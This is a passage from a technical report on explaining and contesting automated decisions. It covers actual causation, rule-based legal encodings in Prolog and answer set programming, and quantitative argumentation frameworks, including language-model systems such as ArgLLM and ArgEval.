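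Any one of the three notaries can be irrelevant to the breach, so the breach has three independent causes. Each involves two notaries acting jointly with the attacker and others. Whether people caused harm jointly or independently matters for punishment.

In the first phase, the replayed steps must resemble the logged run closely enough. It is not enough for each program to repeat its own steps, because the breach may depend on the order in which the programs exchanged messages. But requiring every step to happen in the original order produces counterintuitive causes. Datta and colleagues therefore compare selected parts of the logs. They prove that violations of one class of safety properties always have a cause under their definition, but they work out the details only for a simple programming language without branches or recursion.

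The user is part of the cause despite having followed the rules, so causing a breach is not the same as being at fault. A person can also break the rules without causing the harm. Datta and colleagues mention the film *Flight*, in which a pilot flies drunk and on cocaine, but the plane dives because maintenance staff failed to replace a part.

Another approach defines causes directly over a sequence of actions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) describes a theory in which the primary cause is the action that made the effect true, provided that no later action undid it. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible are indirect causes. Suppose a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers fix it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the plant's having no cooling. The repair is an indirect cause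 because the system had to be working to fail again, and the first failure is also an indirect cause because it made the repair possible. Few investigators would want to list the repair crew among the causes. The paper extends the definition of a primary cause to quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of the reactor core, which ordinary structural equations represent poorly.

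### Who chooses the variables?

The most common objection to actual causation is that the verdict depends on the modeller's choice of variables. In Halpern's own example, the overdetermined forest fire, the lightning and the match are jointly the cause. If the modeller adds a variable for "the match alone starts the fire", the lightning becomes the only cause. Adding variables for all three ways the fire could start makes each a cause by itself. Halpern considers this dependence a feature, since including a mechanism in the model shows that the modeller cares about it. He also says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

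For software, the code limits the modeller's freedom, because the variable F above corresponds to a test that the job-first program contains. But even a model that matches the code can give a strange result. Let E be true if an applicant fails the salary test, so that the program refuses anyone for whom E or F is true. B passed the salary test and failed the citizenship test. If we freeze E at false and lower B's salary, B never reaches the citizenship test and gets the loan. B's high salary is therefore a cause of the refusal under the definition. It isn't a cause in the model that contains only F, although both models describe the same program.

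Problems like this led researchers to add a theory of what is normal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that structural equations alone cannot capture causation. Halpern's 2015 paper gives an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, although there would have been no poison without it. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock fix this by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. It would be abnormal for this assassin to add poison without the antidote there, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

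The same repair removes B's salary from the causes, because a jobless applicant with a low salary who still passes the salary test would be very abnormal. But it also threatens the result for A. To show that the job-first program refused A because of salary, we imagined a jobless non-citizen with a high salary who does not fail the citizenship test, which also contradicts the bank's rule. Leaving out the citizenship test, which A never took, seems less strange than letting B pass a test that B should now fail, but the equations do not contain this judgement. Chockler and Halpern noticed the same difficulty in the bottle example, where Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows Billy's perfectly aimed stone to miss, and 1/2 if it does not.

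An expert who names a cause in a dispute also needs to disclose the causal model used, including any ranking of what is normal, so that the other side can challenge it.

### Searching for causes

Another objection is that finding causes takes too much computation. Under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete. For a set of variables, the problem is complete for Dᴾ, which also contains the problem of checking a sufficient reason for a random forest. Deciding causes is harder still under the earlier definitions.

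Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute degrees of responsibility in linear time for the special case of formulas in which each variable occurs only once, such as the bank's p ∨ (s ∧ c). Their algorithm first works upwards, finding the fewest inputs that must change to flip each part of the formula. For A, p needs one change and s ∧ c needs two. The algorithm then works downwards, counting how many other inputs must change before changing a given input flips the whole formula. Making p true flips the formula without any other changes, so p gets 1. Both s and c need the other to change too, so each gets 1/2.

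*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) offers approximate methods for general models. The basic method, a beam search, builds up interventions one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. An improved method first looks for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then works backwards through the variables that affect those. In a test on a model of attackers trying to steal a master key, with ten attackers, the improved method found the full set of causes in an average of 1.23 seconds, using about 60,000 evaluations of the model.

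The improved method needs to know which variables affect which. Reyd and colleagues tested how errors in this information affect the method, using 300 random models with five to ten variables. With the correct information, the exact version of the method always found all the causes. It found exactly the right causes in 40% of models when they removed up to one true connection per variable, and in 14% when they removed up to two. Adding one or two false connections per variable did not affect the results but typically multiplied the number of evaluations by 1.8 or 2.4. A modeller who isn't sure whether one variable affects another should therefore include the connection.

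Urbaniak and colleagues score each candidate cause by averaging over many randomly sampled choices of which variables to freeze, rather than searching for any choice that reveals a dependence. Under certain conditions, the exact score is positive precisely when the candidate is an actual cause. The method can handle larger models than an exhaustive search can, but if only a few choices reveal the dependence, the sample may miss them.

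In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply related ideas to software-controlled machines. They simulated a car with a neural-network controller on a track with obstacles and studied 32 crashes. For each crash, they looked for a smallest set of obstacles that would produce the same crash with all the others removed. Such a set is closer to a sufficient reason than to an actual cause, although it guarantees the crash only when the other obstacles are absent, not regardless of where they are.

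Applying the definitions naively would have given wrong explanations. A set could include obstacles that the car had not seen when it crashed, so Elimelech and colleagues allow only obstacles it had seen. Removing an obstacle could also replace the original crash with a different one, so they require the car to hit the same obstacle.

The exhaustive method tries every set of observed obstacles. The guided method first removes obstacles at random in 200 simulations to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then puts obstacles back, starting with those with the highest degree, until the crash recurs. An optional last step searches the resulting set for a smaller one. The table gives the median number of simulations and, in brackets, the median number of obstacles in the explanation.

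| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive | Guided | Guided, with last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 (2) | 205 (5) | 237 (2) |
| 9 | 192 (2.5) | 206 (6) | 342 (2.5) |
| 12 | 1,024 (3) | 207 (7) | 335 (3) |
| 15 | 1,152 (3) | 207 (7.5) | 399 (3) |

Guidance saves time only on the more crowded tracks. Without the last step, the explanations are more than twice as long. In all these explanations, only obstacles are possible causes. The model has no variable for the controller that steered into them, so the controller cannot appear in an explanation even if it drove badly.

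## Derivations from rules

Some systems derive their decisions from written rules, so nobody has to reconstruct the process afterwards. The program can print its derivation as a justification, which is a tree or graph of the rules and facts it used to reach its conclusion. Law is a natural test for this approach because statutes already consist largely of rules.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

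Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 pages of a 73-page Act that defines British citizenship. One section makes a child born in the UK a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In simplified form, the program contains these rules:

- x becomes a citizen on date y if x was born in the UK on y, the Act was in force on y, and x had a qualifying parent on y.
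- x had a qualifying parent on y if some parent of x was a citizen on y.
- x had a qualifying parent on y if some parent of x was settled in the UK on y.

Each rule of a logic program has one conclusion and any number of conditions. A fact, such as "William is Peter's father", is a rule with no conditions. The program is written in Prolog, which works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to prove each condition, using other rules, stored facts or answers from the user. If the program asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see how the question bears on Peter's citizenship. After the program reaches a conclusion, the user can type "how" to see the rule it applied, and then ask "how" again about each condition.

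Statutes are full of exceptions, and a case file rarely lists all the ones that don't apply. Prolog handles this with negation as failure, which counts "not Q" as true if every attempt to prove Q fails. This is reasonable if the program has all the relevant facts and rules, but it gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does and deny the baby citizenship, contrary to the Act. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user whether the parents failed to qualify, and only after someone had identified both of them.

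If the parents are found later and neither qualified, the program no longer derives the conclusion that the child is a citizen. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion. Entailment in propositional logic is monotonic, since extra premises never remove a conclusion. The Act itself has no provision for a child whose parents are found later, and the translation revealed this gap.

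### Answer sets

Answer set programming, a later form of logic programming, gives "not" a precise meaning. The bank's policy takes three rules, with an arrow for "if" and a comma for "and":

- grant ← job
- grant ← salary, citizen
- refuse ← not grant

The program for a particular applicant also includes the facts about that applicant. To test whether a set of statements is an answer set:

1. Delete every rule with a condition "not q" where q is in the set.
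2. Remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left.

The set is an answer set if step 3 produces exactly that set. B's only fact is the high salary. The set {salary, refuse} does not contain "grant", so step 2 turns the last rule into the fact "refuse". Step 3 then produces salary and refuse, so this set is an answer set. The set {salary, grant} is not, because nothing derives "grant".

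A program can also have several answer sets, or none. Suppose a manager may waive the bank's conditions, and a programmer writes "waive ← not insist" and "insist ← not waive". One answer set contains "waive" and another contains "insist", and the rules don't determine which to choose. A program containing only the rule "p ← not p" has no answer set, because assuming p removes the only rule that could prove it, and leaving p out proves it.

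### A refusal takes more proving than a grant

One rule and one fact prove that an applicant with a permanent job gets a loan. To prove a refusal, the program has to show that every rule for granting a loan fails. For A, the job rule fails because A has no job, and the other rule fails on both salary and citizenship. A program that checks conditions from left to right stops at salary, so its justification includes the job and the salary, like the trace of the job-first program. If the programmer had written "citizen, salary", the justification would include the job and citizenship.

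For B, a full record of the attempt includes the irrelevant high salary, as the job-first program's log did.

*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys tools that justify conclusions in answer set programming (ASP). Three of the tools differ in what they can explain and in whether they accept choice rules, which let a program pick from a list of conclusions.

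| Tool | Form of justification | Explains why a statement is false | Accepts choice rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | proof tree | yes | no |
| xclingo | graph of true statements | no | yes |
| xASP2 | graph of facts, false statements and assumptions | yes | yes |

The running example is a donkey. The owner sells it if it is old and not a musician, and it is a musician if the owner doesn't sell it. For an old donkey, the rules allow either outcome. If the program chooses the sale and the owner asks why, the s(CASP) tree gives as reasons that the donkey is old and that there is no evidence that it is a musician. The tree justifies the lack of evidence by assuming that the owner sells the donkey, so the explanation is circular. xASP2 marks "not a musician" as an assumption. xclingo omits it and shows only that the donkey is old, so the owner can't tell that the rules also allowed keeping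 it.

For the loan program, xclingo would show even less. Its graphs connect a conclusion only to conditions without "not", and the refusal rule has no such conditions, so B would see the refusal without any reasons. xASP2 would also show that "grant" is false, but not why. Only s(CASP) would include both loan rules in its explanation.

Eiter and colleagues also describe causal justifications, which combine joint causes by multiplication and alternative causes by addition. For an applicant with all three advantages, the justification would be job + (salary × citizenship). A single proof tree would show only one of these two ways to qualify for the loan.

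### School places in Madrid

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built a legal reasoner, s(LAW), on top of s(CASP) and used it to encode the rules for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. Under the encoded rules, a student may get a place by meeting one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living in its district. Students who move from a non-bilingual school to a bilingual section also need an English certificate.

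The authorities can ignore district boundaries in cases of force majeure, roughly an unforeseeable event beyond anyone's control, but the regulations do not list such events in advance. The program covers both possibilities with a pair of rules like "waive" and "insist" above. It does the same for missing documents. A school may also add its own criterion. If that criterion is lawful and serves the law's purpose, the program covers both applying it and not applying it.

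| Student | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large family, sibling at the school, English certificate | place |
| 2 | the same, but no certificate | no place |
| 3 | large family and certificate, but no sibling and outside the district | place, assuming force majeure |
| 4 | sibling at the school, benefits and certificate unknown | place, assuming both |
| 5 | foreign, at a school that favours foreign students | place, if the school applies its criterion |
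| 6 | from an ethnic group that the school favours | no place, because the criterion is unlawful |

The printed justification for student 1's place has 11 lines, and the one for student 2's rejection has 19. Two of those 19 lines concern the missing certificate. The others include requirements that student 2 met and checks that no special criterion applied.

Student 6's justification ends with the statement that the school's criterion discriminates by race. Arias and colleagues entered this statement as a fact, so the program did not derive it. They also entered as a fact that favouring foreign students promotes diversity. A family contesting the decision would probably want to dispute these two facts.

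The tool is meant to help officials use their discretion, not to replace them. Under Spanish law as Arias and colleagues describe it, a court can check the facts, the procedure and the lawfulness of a school's criterion, but it can't overrule a choice between equally lawful options. The justifications suit this division well because they label every assumption. However, the program simplifies the admission rules by leaving out the points that the regulations use to rank applicants when a school has too few places, so its conclusion that an applicant "may obtain a place" doesn't account for competition.

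### Vague crimes and conflicting rulings

*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code. Whether a crime is robbery or snatch theft can depend on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, for which the law sets no measure. The program uses a choice rule to assign a level of adherence, so it produces a separate answer set for each level. New evidence can then rule some levels out.

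Courts also contradict each other. In 2008, Italy's highest court classed neck pain as an illness, which makes causing it a personal injury. In 2022, a lower court in Bari held that it was only pain. The principle that later rulings prevail favours the Bari ruling, while the principle that higher courts prevail favours the 2008 ruling. XAI-LAW leaves the conflict unresolved and adds the statement "contradiction" to the answer set so that a judge will notice it.

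The system can also learn rules from past judgments, such as a rule that slapping someone counts as harming them. Italian courts treat earlier judgments only as guidance, so the program marks any conclusion that depends on a learned rule. In 30 test cases, xclingo took 0.08 seconds on average to produce an explanation, and xASP took 1.65 seconds.

Dovier and colleagues object that s(CASP) may answer a question even when the program as a whole has no answer set. In law, an answer based on one ruling could therefore hide a conflict with another. Arias and colleagues, by contrast, argue that explanations from solvers that compute whole answer sets are incomplete or do not scale. Neither team tests both approaches on the same statute.

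### Do rules explain themselves?

Cabalar and Pearce, in *Logic, Accountability and Design*, doubt the common assumption that a rule-based system needs no further explanation. They point out that such systems may contain many lines of code and take so many steps that even their developers can't follow all the reasoning. Student 2's justification supports their view, since it is long even though the school program is tiny. The full translation of the Nationality Act has about 500 rules, of which the 1983 demonstration ran about 150. Eiter and colleagues consider concise explanations for large programs an open problem. They cite an experiment in which grouping details helped people understand explanations, while omitting details reduced the mental effort required.

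Open texture, the law's use of terms that take judgement to apply, would remain a problem even if better tools made long proofs readable. The Nationality Act refers to "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining either. Sergot and colleagues wrote the program to treat such conditions as met and qualify its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They handled some discretionary powers with an extra rule that applies only if the Secretary of State decides it should. If Peter's application fails because an official doubts his character, the program can show exactly where the doubt enters the derivation, but not whether it is justified.

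### Checking the letters an agency sends

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a way to check an agency's explanations for its decisions, however the decisions were made. The researchers studied CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which must send people a notice explaining each decision about their benefits. They used OpenAI's 2024 language model o1 to translate the regulations into logical rules, each with a citation. The model also translated the explanations in the notices, which the researchers had reconstructed from published appeal decisions. An SMT solver then checked whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision could all be true together. If not, it returned a small set of conflicting statements, with the provisions they came from.

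In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, and the limit used in the check was $2,082. The solver found no conflict, but when the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, it found one and identified the income provision.

All the faulty explanations in the study came from reversing decisions in this way. The study used 50 real cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and 50 reversed copies. The solver's verdict was right every time in four categories and 90% of the time for student status. Finding the right provision was harder, with F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrongly included provisions, ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

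These results provide little evidence about mistakes in real notices. Most readers would see that a letter approving benefits because of excessive income makes no sense, and the study does not report finding an error in a notice that a county actually sent.

The solver's test is also weaker than the entailment test from the start of the report, because an explanation can pass by being consistent with the law, even if the law and the facts don't guarantee the decision. Suppose a county stopped someone's benefits because they owned a bicycle. No rule mentions bicycles, so the solver would find no conflict unless the encoded rules also proved that the person was eligible. The explanation would fail an entailment test, because neither the regulations nor the facts make bicycle owners ineligible.

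### Who answers for a wrong encoding?

A solver can prove that a decision follows from the encoded rules, but not that the rules match the statute. Sergot and colleagues, who encoded the British Nationality Act by trial and error, compare their version to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which have no rigorous proof. A student, Fariba Sadri, translated the Act in two months without expert legal help. Some differences from the Act were deliberate. For example, the program makes an abandoned baby a citizen from the day someone finds it, although the Act implies citizenship from birth.

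Other mistakes are accidental. Dovier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to encode what it means for an object to adhere tightly to a victim's body, and the rules it wrote imply that any physical adherence is tight. Their own code also seems to contain a mistake. They describe a photograph that shows a gap between a victim's handbag and waist, which should exclude the tightest levels of adherence, but the constraint they add excludes the loosest.

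In the CalFresh system, one model translates both the regulations and the notices. In the income case, the two translations were identical, so if the model had misread the regulation and the notice in the same way, the solver would have found no conflict. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to compare the translated rules with the law.

Bovens's definition of accountability suggests that the agency should answer to the applicant for a wrong encoding, just as it would if a clerk had misread the statute. A student, a contractor or a language model may have written the rules, but the agency chose to apply them to people. It can pursue the contractor separately. This also means that someone with legal authority should approve the encoding before the agency uses it.

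Citations help that person compare each rule with its source. XAI-LAW also checks the rules by running the program on decided cases. If the facts of a real case lead to no answer set, the rules are too strict. If the program does not reach the expected result, some rules may be too weak. These tests can reveal only errors that show up in the cases tested.

### Holding the logic to account

Even a faithful encoding can give different results under different logics. Cabalar and Pearce argue that "logic itself needs to be accountable", so engineers should not simply pick whichever reasoning system they like. They propose three groups of adequacy conditions:

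- Sound design: the system should really be a logic, and should preferably build on known ones.
- Fit with the concept: it should capture the intended idea, support suitable reasoning about it, have desirable formal properties and handle new cases without ad hoc repairs.
- Support for explanation: it should work with explanation methods and allow simple steps that a person can follow and accept.

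Most of these conditions call for judgement, and Cabalar and Pearce admit that "Is it logic?" is imprecise. Strong equivalence, a related notion, is exact. Two programs Π₁ and Π₂ are strongly equivalent if they have the same consequences whatever set of rules Γ one adds to both:

C(Π₁ ∪ Γ) = C(Π₂ ∪ Γ) for every Γ.

The rule "refuse ← not grant" and the plain fact "refuse" have the same answer set, {refuse}. If the fact "grant" is added to each, the rule gives {grant} and the plain fact gives {grant, refuse}, so the two are not strongly equivalent. A simplified encoding of a statute needs to be strongly equivalent to the original, because otherwise a later amendment could affect the two versions differently. *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009), which credits the notion to Lifschitz and colleagues, expresses the test for strong equivalence in ordinary propositional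 logic, so a SAT solver can carry it out.

Cabalar and Pearce want every nonmonotonic system to have an underlying monotonic logic in which equivalent programs are always strongly equivalent. Classical logic does not meet this requirement for answer sets. Pearce (2024), in a talk also called *Logic, Accountability and Design*, shows why with an example that can be restated in terms of loans. The rules "grant ← job" and "refuse ← not job", with no facts, have one answer set, {refuse}. Adding "job or not job", which is always true in classical logic, creates a second answer set, {job, grant}. In a weaker logic called here-and-there, "job or not job" is not always true, and programs are equivalent exactly when they are strongly equivalent.

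Experts also disagree about what some short programs mean. Pearce discusses a rule that concludes p if "p or not p" holds. FLP semantics treats the condition as always true and derives p. Under the semantics that Pearce defends, the rule has no answer set. If p meant "grant the loan", a solver using FLP semantics would approve the loan, while one using the semantics Pearce defends would report that the rules were inconsistent.

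Answer sets do not meet every reasonable condition either. Pearce acknowledges, for example, that recording one conclusion as a fact can destroy another. Suppose a bank approves an applicant unless there is a flag, opens a file for everyone it approves, and flags anyone who has a file but no approval:

- approve ← not flag
- file ← approve
- flag ← file, not approve

The only answer set is {approve, file}, so the applicant gets approval and a file. If a clerk enters the file as a fact, {file, flag} becomes a second answer set, and the approval is no longer certain.

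## Arguments for and against a decision

People often object to a decision with a new fact or a counterargument, and someone then has to work out whether the decision still stands. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed doing this by looking only at which arguments attack which, regardless of their content.

### Which arguments can stand together

A framework in Dung's theory is a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them. Suppose B disputes the bank's refusal, and the two sides put forward three arguments:

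- R: The bank should refuse B, who has neither a permanent job nor EU citizenship.
- J: B signed an employment contract last month, so he does have a permanent job.
- T: The contract ends after six months, so the job is not permanent.

J attacks R, and T attacks J. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers, and it is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {R, T} is admissible because T attacks J, the only attacker of R, but {R} is not admissible because R does not attack J.

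The grounded extension is the most cautious verdict, and we build it in steps. We accept T because it has no attackers, reject J because T attacks it, and then accept R because we have rejected J, its only attacker. The grounded extension is {T, R}, so the refusal stands. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension (*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, 2018), although it can be empty.

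Suppose B produces a letter, L, from his employer saying that the contract has since become permanent. L attacks T, and the same steps give {L, J}. The bank's argument for refusal is no longer accepted, and J is accepted again, although B added nothing to J.

The grounded extension is empty if every argument has an attacker, as with the two Italian rulings on neck pain from the last section, which attack each other. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The rulings give two preferred extensions, one for each ruling. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every preferred extension and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. If "lend" and "refuse" attack each other and no other argument attacks them, both are credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted. A bank that lends only when "lend" is sceptically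 accepted would therefore refuse the loan, which puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

Dung also defined stable extensions, conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. According to *Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008), they correspond to the answer sets of a logic program. Like answer sets, they may not exist. For example, three arguments that attack one another in a circle have no stable extension.

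### Weighing the arguments

In Dung's theory, an accepted attacker always defeats its target, but in practice an argument may only weaken another, as when a high salary partly makes up for an insecure job. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) adds supports to the attacks and gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before attacks and supports are counted. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength.

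One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the attackers' strengths v₁, v₂ and so on into a single number:

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

It combines the supporters into vₛ in the same way, and then updates the base score v₀:

- strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are at least as strong
- strength = v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are stronger

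Suppose a lender weighs reasons this way. The claim "lend to B" has a base score of 0.5, B's high salary supports it with strength 0.8, and his lack of a permanent job attacks it with strength 0.6. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. A second supporting reason of strength 0.5 would raise the combined support to 0.9 and the final score to 0.65.

### How much each argument contributed

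One way to attribute the result is to remove an argument and measure how much the claim's final strength changes. Without the salary, the strength would be 0.2, so the salary contributed +0.4. Without the attack from the missing job, it would be 0.9, so the missing job contributed −0.3. The Shapley value, which averages an argument's effect over all orders of adding the arguments, is the same here because neither argument's effect depends on whether the other is present.

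*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the methods disagree. One argument attacks the claim, and a second supports the attacker. For a loan, the attacker might be "the job is insecure" and its supporter "the employer is cutting staff". All three arguments start with a base score of 0.5. The supporter raises the attacker's score to 0.75, and the attacker then lowers the claim's score by 0.375, to 0.125.

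| Method | Insecure job | Staff cuts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The gradient is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as an argument's base score changes slightly. Each method has its own guarantee:

- A removal score is exactly the change that deleting the argument would undo.
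- Shapley values add up to the difference between the claim's base score and its final strength.
- The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small change in a base score.

None of the methods Kampik and colleagues study has all three properties. The removal method can even give a score of 0 to every argument that contributes. If two supporters each have strength 1, the claim rises from 0.5 to 1, but deleting either one leaves it at 1, so both get a removal score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each. The claim's strength is overdetermined by the two supporters, as the forest fire was by lightning and a match.

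Two of the guarantees can also require an argument's score to have opposite signs. Kampik and colleagues construct a case in which one argument affects a claim by several routes. Suppose an applicant's self-employment supports one reason for lending and two reasons against it, and those three reasons have no strength of their own. If self-employment has strength 0.6 and the claim's base score is 0.5, the claim ends at 0.38. Removing self-employment would raise the claim to 0.5, so its removal score is negative. But strengthening it to 0.7 would also raise the claim, to 0.395, so its gradient is positive. Whether self-employment counted against the applicant therefore depends on whether the comparison is with removing it or strengthening it.

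An attribution also depends on which alternative the outcome is compared with. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, explain why one outcome is stronger than another by subtracting an argument's attribution to the second from its attribution to the first. They tested this on a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Before training, they planted a bias by relabelling about 70% of the African-American defendants with a low rating as medium risk, and about 70% of those with a medium rating as high risk.

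For one African-American defendant rated medium, race had the smallest gradient score of the eight inputs (−0.02) when the question was "why medium?" and the largest (0.28) when it was "why medium rather than low?". Across 141 similar defendants, the average rank of race rose from 5.2 to 2.6 with the same change of question.

Yin and colleagues had selected these 141 cases because changing race alone changed the prediction from medium to low. Each decision was therefore biased in the sense defined earlier, and a single solver call can establish this bias. Even the better score often did not rank race first.

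### Language models that write the arguments

The examples so far assume that somebody has supplied the arguments and their scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model do both. Their system, ArgLLM, judges whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those.
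2. In separate prompts, the model scores each argument.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

The claim's own base score is either fixed at 0.5 or estimated by the model. Freedman and colleagues tested these versions on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives the share of correct answers for the version with two arguments.

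| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, claim fixed at 0.5 | ArgLLM, claim scored by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Multi-step questions | GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Medical exams | GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Medical exams | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

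ArgLLM roughly matches the other methods only when the model assigns the claim an initial score, and the graph contains no reasons for that score. If the model gives a claim 0.9, an attacker of strength 0.6 and a supporter of strength 0.3 reduce it only to 0.63, so the system still answers "true" although the arguments favour "false". With the initial score fixed at 0.5, the verdict depends on the arguments, but accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct answer.

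In a successor paper, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) close most of this gap by training the model that scores the arguments. They still start the claim at 0.5, but add a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between one third and two thirds. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so an error in the verdict can be traced back through the formula to adjust the scoring model. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 750 mixed claims and on 1,746 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset. They also measured how well the scores ranked arguments of deliberately decreasing quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

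| Method | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC (balanced accuracy) | Agreement with expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 | |
| Direct answer, best training method for each dataset | 0.659 | 0.485 | |
| Arguments with untrained scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Arguments with scores trained on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| The same, also trained on order and consistency | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |

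Training on verdicts made the answers more accurate, but the scores reflected the quality of the arguments less well. Training on order as well corrected the scores, but the gain on the mixed claims disappeared. A score of 0.9 may therefore not mean that an argument is good, because training adjusted the scores to produce correct verdicts. The system also doesn't check its arguments against outside evidence, so a verdict can follow correctly from false statements.

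### Contesting a verdict

Here, a person contests a decision by adding an argument to the graph, attacking one already there or disputing a score, and the program then recomputes the verdict. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious attack that the model had scored at 0.9. When a person lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

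Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, if each argument in the graph reaches the claim by a single route, strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same for the other side never raises it. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as being on the claim's side. The verdict may not change, even when the claim's strength does. The self-employment example doesn't meet the single-route condition, and there the direction of the effect depends on the starting score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) starts from a desired ranking and looks for changes to the initial strengths that would produce it.

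A correction to an ArgLLM affects only one case, so the system may repeat the mistake in the next. ArgEval, which Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) present in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, uses the same graphs for every case. A language model reads clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and builds one graph for each of nine treatments. Each argument comes with a condition, such as a limit on the patient's fitness. For each patient, the program deletes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and computes the strength of the remaining ones.

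The test used 360 invented patients and took the correct answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. One version of ArgEval matched 80% of the answers. Dejl and colleagues then examined one elderly patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted the graph's scores for one of these treatments, a course of radiotherapy, and clarified two descriptions that the program used to decide whether surgery was possible. Agreement across all the patients rose to 88%, the same as the result of asking the same language model directly.

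The measure is lenient because a score just below 0.5, such as the corrected radiotherapy score, counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". The experiment still shows that one correction can help many other patients, though a bad correction could harm them in the same way.

Anyone who can add arguments to the graph and set their scores can determine the verdict, so somebody has to decide who may edit it. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 keeps any claim with a base score of 0.5 at or below 0.5, however strong its supporters are. In Dung's theory, B's letter is accepted as long as nobody attacks it, even if it is a forgery. A bank that lets applicants add arguments therefore still needs a person or a procedure to judge them.

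### Is the graph the decision process?

*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intrinsic explanations, which are part of the system that decides, from post-hoc ones, which someone constructs for an existing model. ArgLLM's graphs are intrinsic because the program computes the verdict only from their arguments and scores, so anyone with the graph can repeat the calculation. A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to determine its answer in this way, a problem discussed in a later section.

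The guarantee applies only once the graph exists, so it doesn't cover why the model wrote these arguments and not others, or why it scored one at 0.7. If an unstated factor biases the model against a claim, the model can write a weak supporting argument or give a good one a low score. The graph will then record the calculation correctly but omit that factor.

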